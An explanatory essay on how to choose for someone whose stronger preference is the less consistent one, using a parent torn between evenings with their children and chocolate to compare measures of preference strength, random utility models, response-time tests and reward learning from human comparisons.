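# Choosing for a person whose stronger preference is the less consistent one

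## What is the problem of the parent and the chocolate?

The problem of the parent and the chocolate is a puzzle in ethics and the theory of welfare. It arises when someone must choose for another person, and what matters more to that person is also what they want less consistently. The chooser may be a relative planning a sick person's week, a doctor treating an unconscious patient, an official setting the terms of a benefit, or a machine.

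On a common view, someone choosing for another person should follow that person's preferences. A preference is a ranking of one thing above another, and it can show in a person's choices, feelings or judgments about what is best. Preferences differ in strength, which is how much they matter to the person, and in consistency, which is how stable they are across moments and circumstances. Strong preferences are often consistent too, so a chooser can usually ignore the difference between the two properties. In the case of the parent, the difference matters because the stronger preference is the less consistent one.

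Few theorists think that satisfying just any preference makes a person better off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) notes that most defenders of preference-based welfare hold some refined version of it. DesRoches, in *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioral Welfare Economics*, likewise reports that most behavioural economists now think it a mistake to judge how well off people are by what they choose, because choices are swayed by how the options are worded, where a person's attention is directed and whether the person already owns something. Some of these economists appeal instead to "true" preferences, which choices may not reveal. Some philosophers of economics reply that nobody can say how to find these preferences or why they should count.

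### The case

The problem concerns a parent who values their children far more than chocolate. The children often upset the parent by quarrelling, ignoring requests and refusing to go to bed, while chocolate almost never does. For the coming year, a chooser can secure the parent either a weekly evening with the children or a weekly box of chocolate, but not both. Asking the parent does not remove the difficulty, because the answer depends on their mood at the time.

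Suppose the chooser could observe the parent's attitude to each offer at 100 moments over some weeks. The parent favours an offer when they would rather have it than go without, and is averse to it when they would rather go without. The numbers are stipulated rather than measured.

| | Moments in favour | Moments averse | Sum over 100 moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly box of chocolate | 95, at +2 each | 5, at −1 each | 190 − 5 = 185 |
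| Weekly evening with the children | 45, at +10 each | 55, at −4 each | 450 − 220 = 230 |

A chooser who counts moments will pick the chocolate, which the parent favours in 95 moments, over the evening, which the parent favours in 45. The chocolate also wins, by 55 moments to 45, if the chooser compares the two offers directly at each moment. The evening wins in the 45 moments when it is at +10 and loses in the 55 when it is at −4, whether the chocolate is at +2 or −1. A chooser who weighs the moments and adds them up will pick the evening, by 230 to 185.

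The two ways of calculating disagree, and this does not yet tell the chooser what to do. The evening's lead is also fragile. If the parent's bad moments were −5 instead of −4, the evening would total 175 and the chocolate would win on both calculations.

The same tension also arises when the preferences belong to different people. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, under which a very advanced AI would do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. A few people with a strong preference could counterbalance many with a weak one. In the parent's case, the preferences belong to one person at different moments. That may make the weighing easier to accept, since the same person bears the gains and the losses, but it leaves open how to determine the weights.

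### Why a ranking is not enough

The standard economic model of choice does not use weights. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a chapter on the foundations of economics, explains the model with a person called Jill, who writes her options on lined paper, with better ones on higher rows and equally good ones on the same row. She then numbers the rows, and any numbers will do as long as higher rows get higher numbers. These numbers are her utilities, and they show only how her options rank. Economists call this ordinal utility.

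Suppose that the chooser has only a ranked list of three options for each of the 100 moments: the evening, the chocolate, or neither. The order is typically evening, chocolate, neither in a good moment and chocolate, neither, evening in a bad one. The chooser can then only count, because the lists don't show that the evening leads the chocolate by 8 in a good moment and trails it by 6 in a bad one.

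Writing numbers on the lists does not help. The table uses the values −4, −1, +2 and +10. Replacing +10 with +3 keeps them in the same order, so on the ordinal view nothing has changed. But the evening now totals 135 − 220 = −85, far below the chocolate's 185. Since renumbering that preserves the order can reverse which total is higher, the totals carry no information about the parent.

The chooser needs a measure of the gaps between options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy poses the general question: if someone prefers both A and C to B, how much do they prefer A to B, compared with how much they prefer C to B? Answering it requires a cardinal scale, which can be either an interval scale or a ratio scale. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, differences can be compared, so the step from 41 to 43 degrees equals the step from 27 to 29. On a ratio scale, such as length,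 it also makes sense to call one thing twice as long as another.

An interval scale is enough for the parent. It only permits renumberings that multiply every value by some positive number *a* and add some constant *b*. The evening then sums to 230*a* + 100*b* and the chocolate to 185*a* + 100*b*. The difference is 45*a*, which is always positive, so the evening still has the higher total. An interval scale has no fixed zero point, but this doesn't matter as long as "neither" is on the scale as a third option and is renumbered in the same way as the other two.

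The calculation does assume a single scale for all 100 moments, and this is the more doubtful step. Suppose that a unit of liking in an angry moment is worth two units in a calm one. Doubling every number from the 55 bad moments puts the chocolate ahead by at least 270. Nothing in the parent's ranking at any one moment could show which conversion is right. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who has tried to work out how to combine a person's scattered preferences into a single utility function for an AI to follow, ran into the same problem. In the Future of Life Institute's interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he says that preferences must be put on a common scale before they can be added, and that he had found no intrinsically good way of doing so. His working method gives the best possible outcome a value of one and the average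 outcome a value of zero, then weights each preference by how strongly the person feels it. He regards several other methods as acceptable too.

Earlier economists had treated utility as a quantity of pleasure. At the start of the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody had an accurate way to measure pleasure, so social scientists should confine themselves to rankings. Anyone who wants to bring back strength of preference needs to explain how to measure it.

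### Measures of strength

The simplest measure of a preference's strength, and the best one to begin with, is how much the person would give up to satisfy it. If the parent would give up five boxes of chocolate for one evening, the evening matters more to them than a single box, and the number of boxes gives some idea of how much more. Cost-benefit analysis applies the same idea with money as the common unit. Money works less well for comparing preferences between people than within one person, since a rich parent may spend on a whim a sum that a poor parent could not raise however much they wanted something, but the chooser here has only one parent to consider. Sacrifice can also measure preferences that the person does not feel at the moment.

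Risk offers another route. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, building on an idea of Frank Ramsey's, showed in 1944 how to derive an interval scale from choices between lotteries. Put the evening at 1 and "neither" at 0, and ask a calm parent to choose between the chocolate for certain and a ticket that brings the evening with probability *p* and otherwise nothing. Adjust *p* until the parent does not mind which of the two they get. At that point

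u(chocolate) = *p* × u(evening) + (1 − *p*) × u(neither) = *p*.

In a good moment, the parent values the evening at 10 and the chocolate at 2, so they are indifferent at *p* = 0.2 and the chocolate is worth a fifth of the evening. In a bad moment, the parent ranks the options differently, so the chooser has to change the test. The parent now compares "neither" for certain with a ticket that gives either the chocolate or the evening. With the chocolate at +2 and the evening at −4, they accept the ticket only if the chance of chocolate is above two thirds.

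The method works for anyone whose preferences over lotteries meet four conditions listed by the writer niplav, though real people sometimes violate each of them. Completeness means the person can compare any two lotteries. Transitivity means that if they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. Continuity means that for any three outcomes in order of preference, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good to them as the middle one. Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two they prefer.

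Measuring the strength of a preference by sacrifice and by risk can give different results. Suppose the parent would trade five boxes for an evening when both are certain, but hates waiting for the result of a draw. Offered one box for certain or an even chance of an evening, this parent takes the box. The trade implies that a box is worth about a fifth of an evening (if five boxes are worth five times one), while the lottery choice implies that it is worth more than half. The lottery figure includes the parent's dislike of uncertainty, which can't be separated out using that choice alone.

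Felt intensity is a separate and older measure. Jeremy Bentham treated utility as a sensation that varied in intensity and duration. Armstrong's weights are in this tradition, and his examples in the Future of Life Institute interview are a mild preference for going to the cinema with a friend and an overwhelming desire for chocolate. But what people feel most strongly about is often not what they would give the most for. Someone may go months without thinking about their eyesight, and so without feeling anything about it, and would still part with nearly everything they own to keep it. A chooser who went by felt intensity would put that person's all-consuming craving for chocolate ahead of their eyesight, even though they would give up the chocolate for the price of a bus ticket.

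Motivational pull, the force with which a preference moves someone to act, can differ from both. A smoker lights another cigarette against their own resolution, and on the same day would pay a month's wages for a cure. But they also give up money and health for cigarettes, so their sacrifices are evidence for both preferences. What a person would give up also depends on when they are asked. During a craving, their answer tends to follow the pull, but after breakfast it may not. The parent's answer varies too. On a good day they would trade many boxes of chocolate for an evening, and on a bad day they would have to be given boxes to accept one.

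The last measure is a thing's importance in someone's life, meaning how many of their plans, ties and habits depend on it, and how different a person they would be without it. Importance can conflict with enjoyment, as in a small example from Arbital. A vegetarian is to get a slice of pizza, and the topping that would taste best to them is pepperoni. Bringing them pepperoni seems a poor way to help, although they would enjoy it most. Importance is harder to quantify than the other measures, and it applies to large parts of a life, such as being a vegetarian or a parent. A religious person may build their whole week around their faith and still miss one service for a modest reward. This makes importance awkward for the chooser to use, because the decision is about one evening a week, and most of what makes the children important to the parent does not depend on that evening.

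### Having children and having one more evening

The chooser is deciding between one more evening with the children and one more box of chocolate, so the relevant quantity is marginal value, or how much each would add to what the parent already has. Knowing that the parent values their children far more than chocolate doesn't settle the choice, because that describes total value, or how much the parent would lose if the children, or all chocolate, disappeared from their life.

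A parent can value their children more than chocolate and still, without inconsistency, prefer chocolate to one more evening with them. A parent whose job keeps them away until the children's bedtime would get a great deal from one free evening a week. A parent who already spends six evenings a week with them might get little from a seventh, and might sensibly prefer the chocolate. Both may love their children equally, and both would give up chocolate for good to keep them.

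Ordinary statements of preference tend to leave out what the speaker already has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of someone who says they prefer having a dog to having a cat. They may mean that they prefer a dog and no cat to a cat and no dog. If they already own a cat, they may mean that they would like a dog as well, and if they already own a dog, that they would rather not add a cat. "Children over chocolate" is incomplete in the same way, so a chooser who takes it as a claim about the next free evening reads more into it than the parent said. The +10 and the −4 in the table apply to the extra evening, for a parent whose children are there in any case.

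The stakes also affect how consistent the parent looks. If, in any of the 55 moments when they want the evening off, they learned that one of the children was in danger and that they could keep the child safe only by giving up chocolate for life, an ordinary parent would agree at once, however angry they were. The parent therefore ranks the children's safety above chocolate in all 100 moments, which is steadier than their liking for chocolate. An angry parent can coherently want the children to be safe but somewhere else, because these are separate preferences. The preference for the children's safety hardly wavers, while the preference for their company on a weekday evening wavers a good deal.

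A parent can strongly prefer a child's safety to chocolate without holding that it outranks any amount of chocolate. That further claim would make the preference lexicographic, as in a dictionary, where the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters are the same. The chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* gives the example of Helen, who ranks cars by fuel efficiency and looks at acceleration only to break a tie. In *Stuart Armstrong's Shortform*, Armstrong observes that such rankings come naturally to people, who readily say that no amount of money is worth one human life. He thinks that claim is mistaken, partly because money can be used to save lives, and partly because once chances are involved, a strict lexicographic ranking makes the second-ranked thing worthless in every realistic case. Someone with that ranking would have to prefer a one-in-a-trillion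 chance of extending a person's life by a microsecond over having a billion euros to spend.

Real parents drive to the shop for chocolate with the children in the back seat, accepting a very small risk to the children for a very small pleasure. Safety matters enormously more to them than chocolate, but only by a finite amount, so it makes sense to ask how much the evening matters too.

### Fluctuation, cycles and conflict within a moment

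"Inconsistent" can mean several things, and only some of them are true of the parent.

The table shows fluctuation, meaning that the preference points one way at one time and the other way at another. This need not be a fault. People want coffee at seven in the morning and beer on a hot afternoon after mowing the lawn, and *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* explains why economists see no contradiction there. People rank whole situations, including everything in them that matters to them, so coffee with breakfast and coffee after mowing the lawn are different items in the ranking. Similarly, an evening with cheerful children and an evening with sulking ones could be different items, and a parent who wants one and dreads the other has not changed their mind.

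This defence can excuse too much. If every difference of circumstance makes a new item, no one is ever inconsistent, and the requirement of consistency rules nothing out. The chapter reports a principle of John Broome's that is meant to prevent this, under which two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. For the parent, much then depends on whose mood is in question, and when. If the quarrel will still be going on during the evening, the evening will be worse and the parent has a reason to want it less. But the offer covers a whole year of evenings, and the parent can infer very little from a quarrel on Monday about an evening in March. If Monday's anger makes the parent value the March evening less, the parent's valuation has changed even though the evening has not.

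People do let the mood of the moment spread in this way. The magazine The Psychologist describes an experiment by a researcher named Mahy in which nearly 80 per cent of the children said they would prefer pretzels to water. She gave them all pretzels to eat during a six-minute story, then asked what they would like when they came back the next day. Nearly 70 per cent now said water, although being thirsty now did not mean they would be thirsty then. After a drink, most of them again wanted pretzels for the next day. The older children did no better than the younger ones. The experiment shows that someone can mistake a momentary preference for a view about the future, though it does not show that adults do this about their families.

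Preferences can also reverse predictably with the delay between choosing a thing and consuming it. *Predicting Hunger*, a study of how appetite and delay affect choice, describes this as dynamic inconsistency. Rohin Shah, interviewed on the podcast AXRP (2020), gives the example of someone who would rather have two chocolates in 31 days than one in 30. When the thirtieth day comes, that person typically takes the single chocolate at once. The parent's reversals, by contrast, depend on the children's behaviour and the parent's own tiredness, so a chooser cannot predict them from the date alone.

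Anyone who collects people's preferences in order to act on them faces the practical question of whether a change of mind deserves respect. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues examine this question for AI systems built to follow people's moral judgements. Such systems usually treat those judgements as fixed, but people revise them over time, and some of the revisions are legitimate changes in moral reasoning.

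Cyclic preference is a different matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and who will pay ten cents for each exchange she likes. If she starts with A, a dealer can swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A, leaving her with A again and thirty cents less. Philosophers call this a money pump, and many regard it as proof that such preferences are irrational, though the argument assumes that she will keep paying regardless of her earlier trades. Armstrong doubts that people do. In his example, someone trades chocolate mousse for cherry pie and cherry pie for maple pie, notices the circle, and stops.

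The parent's preferences do not form a cycle of this kind. A cycle needs at least three options, since nobody can prefer the evening to the chocolate and the chocolate to the evening at the same moment and in the same respect. Even with "neither" as a third option, the parent ranks the options from best to worst at every moment in the table. Someone could still drain money from the parent by selling them a swap from evening to chocolate on an angry Monday and a swap back on a calm Tuesday. If the evening is Thursday's, the parent has paid twice for nothing. Paying to go back and forth can be worthwhile, as it is for a commuter who buys a ticket into town every morning and another home every night and gets something for each. The parent wastes money only because both swaps are made before Thursday comes.

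The parent may also be in conflict within a single moment, wanting the evening and dreading it at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such cases using partial preferences, each of which ranks the options in only one respect. An architect's client, for example, may rank designs one way for cost and another way for beauty. If these rankings disagree about some pair of designs, the client is in conflict, even if their overall ranking never changes. Conflict and fluctuation are therefore independent. One parent could want the evening on balance in all 100 moments and still dread it a little in each, while another could wholeheartedly want it in some moments and wholeheartedly want to avoid it in others.

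Suppose that affection contributes +10 to the evening in all 100 moments, and that irritation subtracts 14 in 55 of them. The evening is then worth +10 in 45 moments and −4 in the other 55, as in the table. On this breakdown, the parent's affection is more consistent than their taste for chocolate, and all the variation comes from the irritation. But the same row fits a parent whose affection disappears in the bad moments, and a chooser who has only the 100 overall values cannot tell these two parents apart.

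## Does choosing something more often show that it is wanted more?

In the table of 100 moments, the chooser knew how much the parent valued each offer. A real chooser usually sees only the parent's choices, such as how often the parent took the chocolate and how often the parent turned down the evening. A long tradition in psychology and economics treats choices as enough to show how strong a preference is, on the grounds that people choose more consistently between two things when they care more about the difference. This reasoning puts the parent's preferences in the opposite order from the averages in the table.

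### The random utility model

The usual tool is the random utility model, in which people choose what they value most plus random error. Suppose A has the value v(A) for someone, and at the moment of choice they misjudge it by an error e(A), which may be positive or negative. They choose A over B whenever

v(A) + e(A) > v(B) + e(B).

If a person values A only slightly more than B, their errors will often lead them to choose B, but the errors will rarely be large enough to do that if they value A far more. How often they choose A therefore indicates how much more they value it, relative to the usual size of their errors.

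Getting a number out of the frequency requires an assumption about the distribution of the errors. The most common one gives the logistic form,

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)),

where d is the difference in value between A and B, in units of the error. When d is 0, the person chooses A half the time. When d is 1 they choose it about 73 per cent of the time, and when d is 3, about 95 per cent. An observer who knows the frequency *p* can work backwards with d = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

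The idea came from psychology. In 1927, L. L. Thurstone treated a comparison between two things as a comparison between two noisy impressions of them, with errors that follow the normal, bell-shaped curve. In 1959, R. Duncan Luce derived the logistic form by assuming that the odds of choosing A over B do not depend on what else is on offer. Gérard Debreu's *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958) examined when frequencies of choice can serve as a scale of utility. Roughly, they must behave like distances along a line, so that if A is far above B and B is above C, then A is chosen over C more often than over B. Where that holds, economists can recover something like the interval scale that Pareto had told them to do without, and they can do so without using lotteries.

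There is good evidence for the basic pattern. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) count it among the most robust facts in psychology that people compare two stimuli, such as lights or sounds, more accurately when the difference in brightness or loudness is larger. The same pattern holds for matters of taste, such as favourite colours. In a 1951 experiment by Mosteller and Nogee, people chose the gamble with the higher estimated utility more often when the difference in utility was larger, though they did not always choose it.

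How often a person chooses one option over another measures the difference in value only in units of the error. A frequency of 95 per cent could come from a large difference with large errors or a small difference with small ones. Frequencies are therefore a safe way to compare the strength of two preferences only if the errors are similar in both.

### The parent's choices in the model

In the table, the evening is worth 2.3 on average and the chocolate 1.85. But the parent chooses the chocolate over nothing in 95 moments out of 100, which gives d = ln(95/5), or about 2.94, and the evening over nothing in 45, which gives d = ln(45/55), or about −0.20. On this reading, the parent likes chocolate a good deal and mildly dislikes the evenings.

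A chooser who saw only these two comparisons would have no sign that anything was wrong, but the third reveals a problem. If the chocolate is 2.94 above nothing and the evening is 0.20 below it, the gap between them is 3.14, and the parent should choose the chocolate over the evening about 96 times in 100. They actually choose it 55 times. Any model in which the frequency depends only on the gap in value, logistic or not, would predict more than 95, because the gap between the chocolate and the evening is wider than the gap between the chocolate and nothing.

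The chooser might instead look for the values that best fit all three comparisons together, giving each comparison equal weight.

| Comparison | Parent's choices per 100 | Predicted from the first two rows | Best fit to all three rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate over nothing | 95 | 95 | 79 |
| Evening over nothing | 45 | 45 | 61 |
| Chocolate over evening | 55 | 96 | 71 |

The best fit is off by 16 points in every row. It also now places the evenings 0.44 above nothing, although the parent turned them down in 55 of 100 moments and none of the parent's choices have changed. Whether the model implies that the parent likes or dislikes the evenings therefore depends on whether anyone also asked about chocolate.

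### Errors that are really moods

The model's assumption about error is the one that fails. The logistic form requires errors to have the same size and shape for every option and to be unrelated to anything else about the moment. But the parent's "errors" in the model are mostly moods, which barely change the value of the chocolate and greatly change the value of the evening. In the table, the standard deviation is about 0.65 for the chocolate and about 7 for the evening.

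Letting the evening have a larger error than the chocolate makes the estimate worse. If the errors follow a bell curve with the spread found in the table, the 45 per cent implies that the evening is worth about −0.9, a stronger dislike than before. With any symmetric error, however large, the option a person chooses more than half the time comes out as the one they prefer.

The shape of the error matters more than its size. The evening's value is 7.7 above its average of 2.3 in 45 moments and 6.3 below it in 55, so it is below average in most moments. A model with errors skewed in this way assigns the evening its correct value and still predicts that it is chosen 45 per cent of the time. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out more generally that choosing *x* over *y* more than half the time does not prove that *x* has the higher underlying utility, since the rarer choices may come from much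 larger differences in utility. But a chooser can't infer the shape of the error from the choices, which would be the same if the good moments were worth +3 instead of +10.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues note that nothing can be learned about preferences from choices without some assumption about the errors, and that a suitable assumption can support any conclusion. As an example of this problem in practice, they cite two economists, Buschena and Zilberman, who analysed one set of choices between gambles in two ways. Newer theories of risk fit the data better than the standard theory when the economists assumed errors of equal size, but the standard theory did as well as its rivals when they let the size vary.

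Another repair is to record the parent's mood and estimate a value for each mood separately. This removes the contradiction between the rows, but the parent in the table always takes the evening in a good mood and never in a bad one, so the estimates of d go to plus infinity and minus infinity. This happens because d is measured relative to the parent's errors, and within each mood there are none. The chooser then has to vary the offers instead. In a good mood the parent would give up five boxes of chocolate for an evening, and in a bad mood they would want two boxes as compensation for accepting an evening (if boxes are worth +2 each and their values add up). Averaged over the 100 moments, that makes an evening worth 1.15 boxes. Strength is now measured by what the parent would give up, and the frequency of the choices is used only to determine how common each mood is.

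### What the speed of a choice adds

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues propose a different source of information, how long a person takes to choose. People decide faster when the options are further apart in value. This is well established for simple judgements, such as which of two numbers is larger, and studies of choices about risk and delay have found it too. A quicker choice therefore suggests a larger difference in value.

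Their main theorem turns this into a test that needs no assumption about the shape of the errors. Suppose someone chooses *x* over *y* with a frequency *p* above one half. Then *x* has at least as high an underlying utility as *y* if, for every length of time *t*, the share of their *y* choices made within *t* is at most *p*/(1 − *p*) times the share of their *x* choices made within *t*. Loosely, the less frequent choice must not be much faster than the more frequent one, because it might then come from rare but very large differences in favour of *y*.

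The parent's choices between the evening and nothing fail the test. The parent refuses the evening 55 times, when the options differ by 4, and accepts it 45 times, when they differ by 10. Suppose a refusal takes two seconds and an acceptance takes one. After a second and a half, the parent has made all of the acceptances and none of the refusals. The share of acceptances made, 1, is more than 55/45 times the share of refusals made, 0, so the chooser cannot conclude that the parent prefers nothing to the evening. The choices between the evening and the chocolate fail in the same way. The choices between the chocolate and nothing pass, because the five refusals come from a difference of only 1 and would be slower than the acceptances.

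The test would therefore stop the chooser from inferring that the parent dislikes the evenings, but it could not show that the parent values them. Both shares eventually reach 100 per cent, so the condition can hold only for the option chosen more often, and the theorem can never show that the other option is preferred. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that the test recovers every preference correctly when the errors are symmetric, so a researcher who believes in the logistic form loses nothing by using it. The published version, *Time Will Tell* (2021), adds that the method is simple to apply and predicts choices with remarkable accuracy.

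For an angry parent, the weakest assumption is the link between speed and value. The theorem still holds with some extra noise in the timing, as long as the noise has an independent source and does not systematically reverse the link. But anger and tiredness are not independent of the parent's values at the moment of choosing. A furious parent may immediately refuse something they would only mildly regret accepting, and an exhausted one may take a long time over everything. If temper made the refusals faster than the acceptances, the test would indicate that the parent dislikes the evenings, and the chooser would again reach the wrong conclusion.

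### Whether feeling makes choices less steady

*In Search of Homo Economicus* (Lee, Amir and Ariely, 2009) reports experiments in which people chose more consistently when they relied more on their emotional reactions. This is some evidence against the idea, which the parent's case may suggest, that people generally choose inconsistently when they have strong feelings.

In all five of their experiments, participants studied eight or ten electronic gadgets, such as a pen with a built-in radio, and then chose between every possible pair. The researchers counted three-way cycles like the stamp collector's. Earlier research suggests that pictures provoke more emotion than words. In the first experiment, which had 534 online participants, those who chose between pictures of the gadgets averaged 2.7 cycles, against 4.6 for those who saw only the names. The second experiment tested whether pictures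 reduce cycles by helping people remember what they chose before. It added a group of students who saw both names and pictures, and who should have had the fewest cycles if memory were the explanation. That group averaged 1.2 cycles, close to the 1.4 of the names group and well above the 0.4 of the pictures group.

The remaining experiments varied the method. Among 88 students, those who saw colour photographs averaged 1.1 cycles, and those who saw black-and-white ones averaged 2.2. In an online experiment, people first recalled either two or ten occasions when trusting their feelings had turned out well. Recalling ten is harder and tends to undermine that trust, and the people asked for two were more consistent afterwards. In the last and smallest experiment, 40 students chose while memorising a number. Those with ten digits to remember had less attention to spare for deliberation and averaged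 0.7 cycles, while those with three digits averaged 1.9. When Lee and colleagues pooled the data, they also found that gadgets other students had rated as more exciting than useful were less likely to appear in a cycle.

The five experiments used four different approaches and all found the same pattern, so the result is hard to dismiss as chance, even though some of the individual differences only just reach statistical significance. It counts against a general rule that emotional preferences are inconsistent. But participants were choosing between gadgets, and each did so in a single sitting, which left little time for their mood to change. Lee and colleagues say that they studied quick reactions of liking and disliking, and they warn against extending the results to very strong emotional states. The results therefore don't cover love for one's children or fury at bedtime.

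The parent's result on their measure would also depend heavily on when the questions were asked. At any one moment in the table, the parent ranks the chocolate, the evening and nothing without a cycle. But if a researcher asks the three questions on three separate days, and the moods on those days are independent, the parent's answers will form a cycle with a probability of 0.2475, compared with 0.25 for someone who answers by tossing a coin. A parent with intelligible reasons for every answer would then look almost exactly like someone with no preferences. Lee and colleagues suggest a study with one choice a day as a next step, which would be more relevant to the parent than the five studies they ran.

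Later work casts some doubt on this measure. Alos Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) used response times and choice frequencies to separate cycles caused by noise from cycles in people's actual preferences. In two datasets, a substantial proportion of the cycles reflected actual preferences. Fewer cycles may therefore mean less noise, as Lee and colleagues assume, or a change in how people compare the options.

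### Training AI systems on comparisons

Developers of chatbots face the parent's problem on a large scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they show people two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then fit a reward model, which assigns each response a score, and train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly. They usually fit the scores with the logistic model described above, which they call the Bradley-Terry model.

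*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines what happens when the data leave out something that affects people's answers, which it calls hidden context. This may be who is answering, what standard they have in mind, or even the day of the week. The main example is a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college in the United States. Most of its users are from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for students on low incomes. Training on the users' comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which benefits most users a little but harms the poorer students a great deal. The same happens with the parent's moods, where the more frequent mild preference outweighs the less frequent intense one.

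The main theorem of Siththaranjan and colleagues shows that, with unlimited data and every pair equally likely to come up, the fitted scores rank the options by their Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others. In 100 moments, the parent's chocolate wins 95 times against the option of nothing and 55 times against the evening, for a total of 150. The evening wins 45 times against each of its rivals, for a total of 90. The option of nothing wins 5 times against the chocolate and 55 times against the evening, for a total of 60. The best fit in the table above has the same totals. For example, it predicts 79 and 71 wins for the chocolate, which also add up to 150. The totals match because fitting the model adjusts the scores until the predicted number of wins for each option equals the actual number.

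A Borda count scores an option by how many rivals it beats, not by how much it beats them, so the result depends on which other options are included. Suppose we add a concert ticket and a massage, which the parent values at +5 and +6 at every moment. The chocolate always loses to both, so its score stays at 150. The evening beats both in the 45 good moments, so its score rises to 180. The evening now ranks above the chocolate, although the parent's attitude to the two hasn't changed.

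Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if the effects of hidden context are independent and identically distributed across the options, and not too unusual in form, the fitted scores rank the options by their average values. The moods don't meet this condition, because they change the value of the evening by 14 points and that of the chocolate by 3. They also prove that any method of learning from comparisons, however much data it has, will rank the average values wrongly for some people or groups.

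They propose having the model estimate a whole distribution of scores for each response instead of a single number. They tried this on comparisons in which some people had judged responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, with no record of which standard applied. They then tested it with prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model ranked the harmful answer higher in 25.1 per cent of cases. One version of the new model, which scored each response by the low end of its distribution, did so in 13.4 per cent, and its accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2 to 66.2 per cent.

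Half of this proposal is useful for the parent. A wide distribution for the evening would alert the chooser that the data is missing something they should ask about. But judging each option by its low end would be a mistake. The low end is −4 for the evening and −1 for the chocolate, while choosing nothing always scores 0, so a chooser this cautious would give the parent neither. Avoiding the worst case makes sense for harmful answers because a single one can do serious damage, which a bad evening with the children does not.

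*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much such methods can lose by a ratio called distortion. This is the best average utility that any policy could achieve divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst case over all possible populations of users. Each user in the model follows the logistic form with their own utilities, which lie between 0 and 1, and a number β measures how reliably people choose what is better for them. If each user makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about β/2. At β = 5, a user choosing between options with utilities 0 and 1 picks the better one 99.3 per cent of the time, yet for every method there is some population for which it obtains at most about 40 per cent of the best achievable average.

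The standard method has a distortion of at least about β, roughly twice the minimum. When developers also require the chatbot to stay close to its original behaviour, as they normally do, the distortion can grow exponentially with β, and with some ways of picking the pairs it has no upper limit. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no rival would beat in more than half of comparisons, has a distortion of about β/2 in all these cases. It would not help the parent, because it would still pick the chocolate, which beats both of its rivals more than half the time.

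These are worst cases, and the parent's situation is far from one. With the table rescaled so that −4 becomes 0 and +10 becomes 1, the evening averages 0.45 and the chocolate about 0.42, a ratio of only 1.08. Someone whose good moments were much rarer and much better could lose far more. Gölz and colleagues also note that the problem would disappear if a method could ask a person with fixed utilities each question many times, because the frequencies of the answers would reveal those utilities. The chooser can question the parent as often as they like, but the parent's utilities change with mood. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) studies distortion for groups within a population. For the parent, the equivalent would be a guarantee for each mood as well as for the average.

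### What behaviour alone cannot settle

Choices carry too little information about how strong a preference is. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even a complete record of everything a person does and would do in any situation would not determine the person's preferences.

They describe a person by two components. The reward function specifies how good each action in each situation is for the person, and the planner turns the reward function into behaviour, with all the person's biases and lapses. An observer sees only the behaviour. By the first theorem, which is almost trivial, any behaviour can be produced from any reward function by some planner. Every set of preferences therefore fits the observed behaviour if we attribute the right kind of irrationality to the person.

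Most scientific theories face a similar problem, and scientists usually deal with it by favouring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this does not help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. In any reasonable programming language, some absurd explanations are about as short as an explanation can be. One is that the parent wants nothing and merely behaves this way. Another is that the parent is perfectly rational and wants exactly what they do at each moment, so they succeed every time they refuse an evening. A third is that the parent is perfectly irrational and always does the opposite of what they want.

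Most people would say that the parent values the evenings and sometimes loses their temper. The parent would behave the same way if they hated the evenings and had a planner that did the opposite of what their preferences called for. Reversing both the preferences and the planner adds almost nothing to the length of the program, so simplicity can't distinguish the parent's preferences from their exact opposites. The sensible explanation is also probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last claim as a conjecture but don't prove it, and the problem of reversed preferences doesn't depend on it.

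A chooser who relies on behaviour alone could in principle make a large mistake. For any plan they adopt, some reward function fits everything they have seen but makes the plan fall short by at least half as much as any plan could.

Yet people regularly judge each other's preferences and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they did not learn from observing behaviour. One example is that failing to reach a goal does not show that the person wanted to fail. Most people would apply this to a parent who shouts at the children and is sorry an hour later. The random utility model also needs a normative assumption, that departures from what a person values are random, and the response-time test needs the assumption that people decide faster when more is at stake. The theorem allows such methods and shows only that the data cannot supply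 their assumptions.

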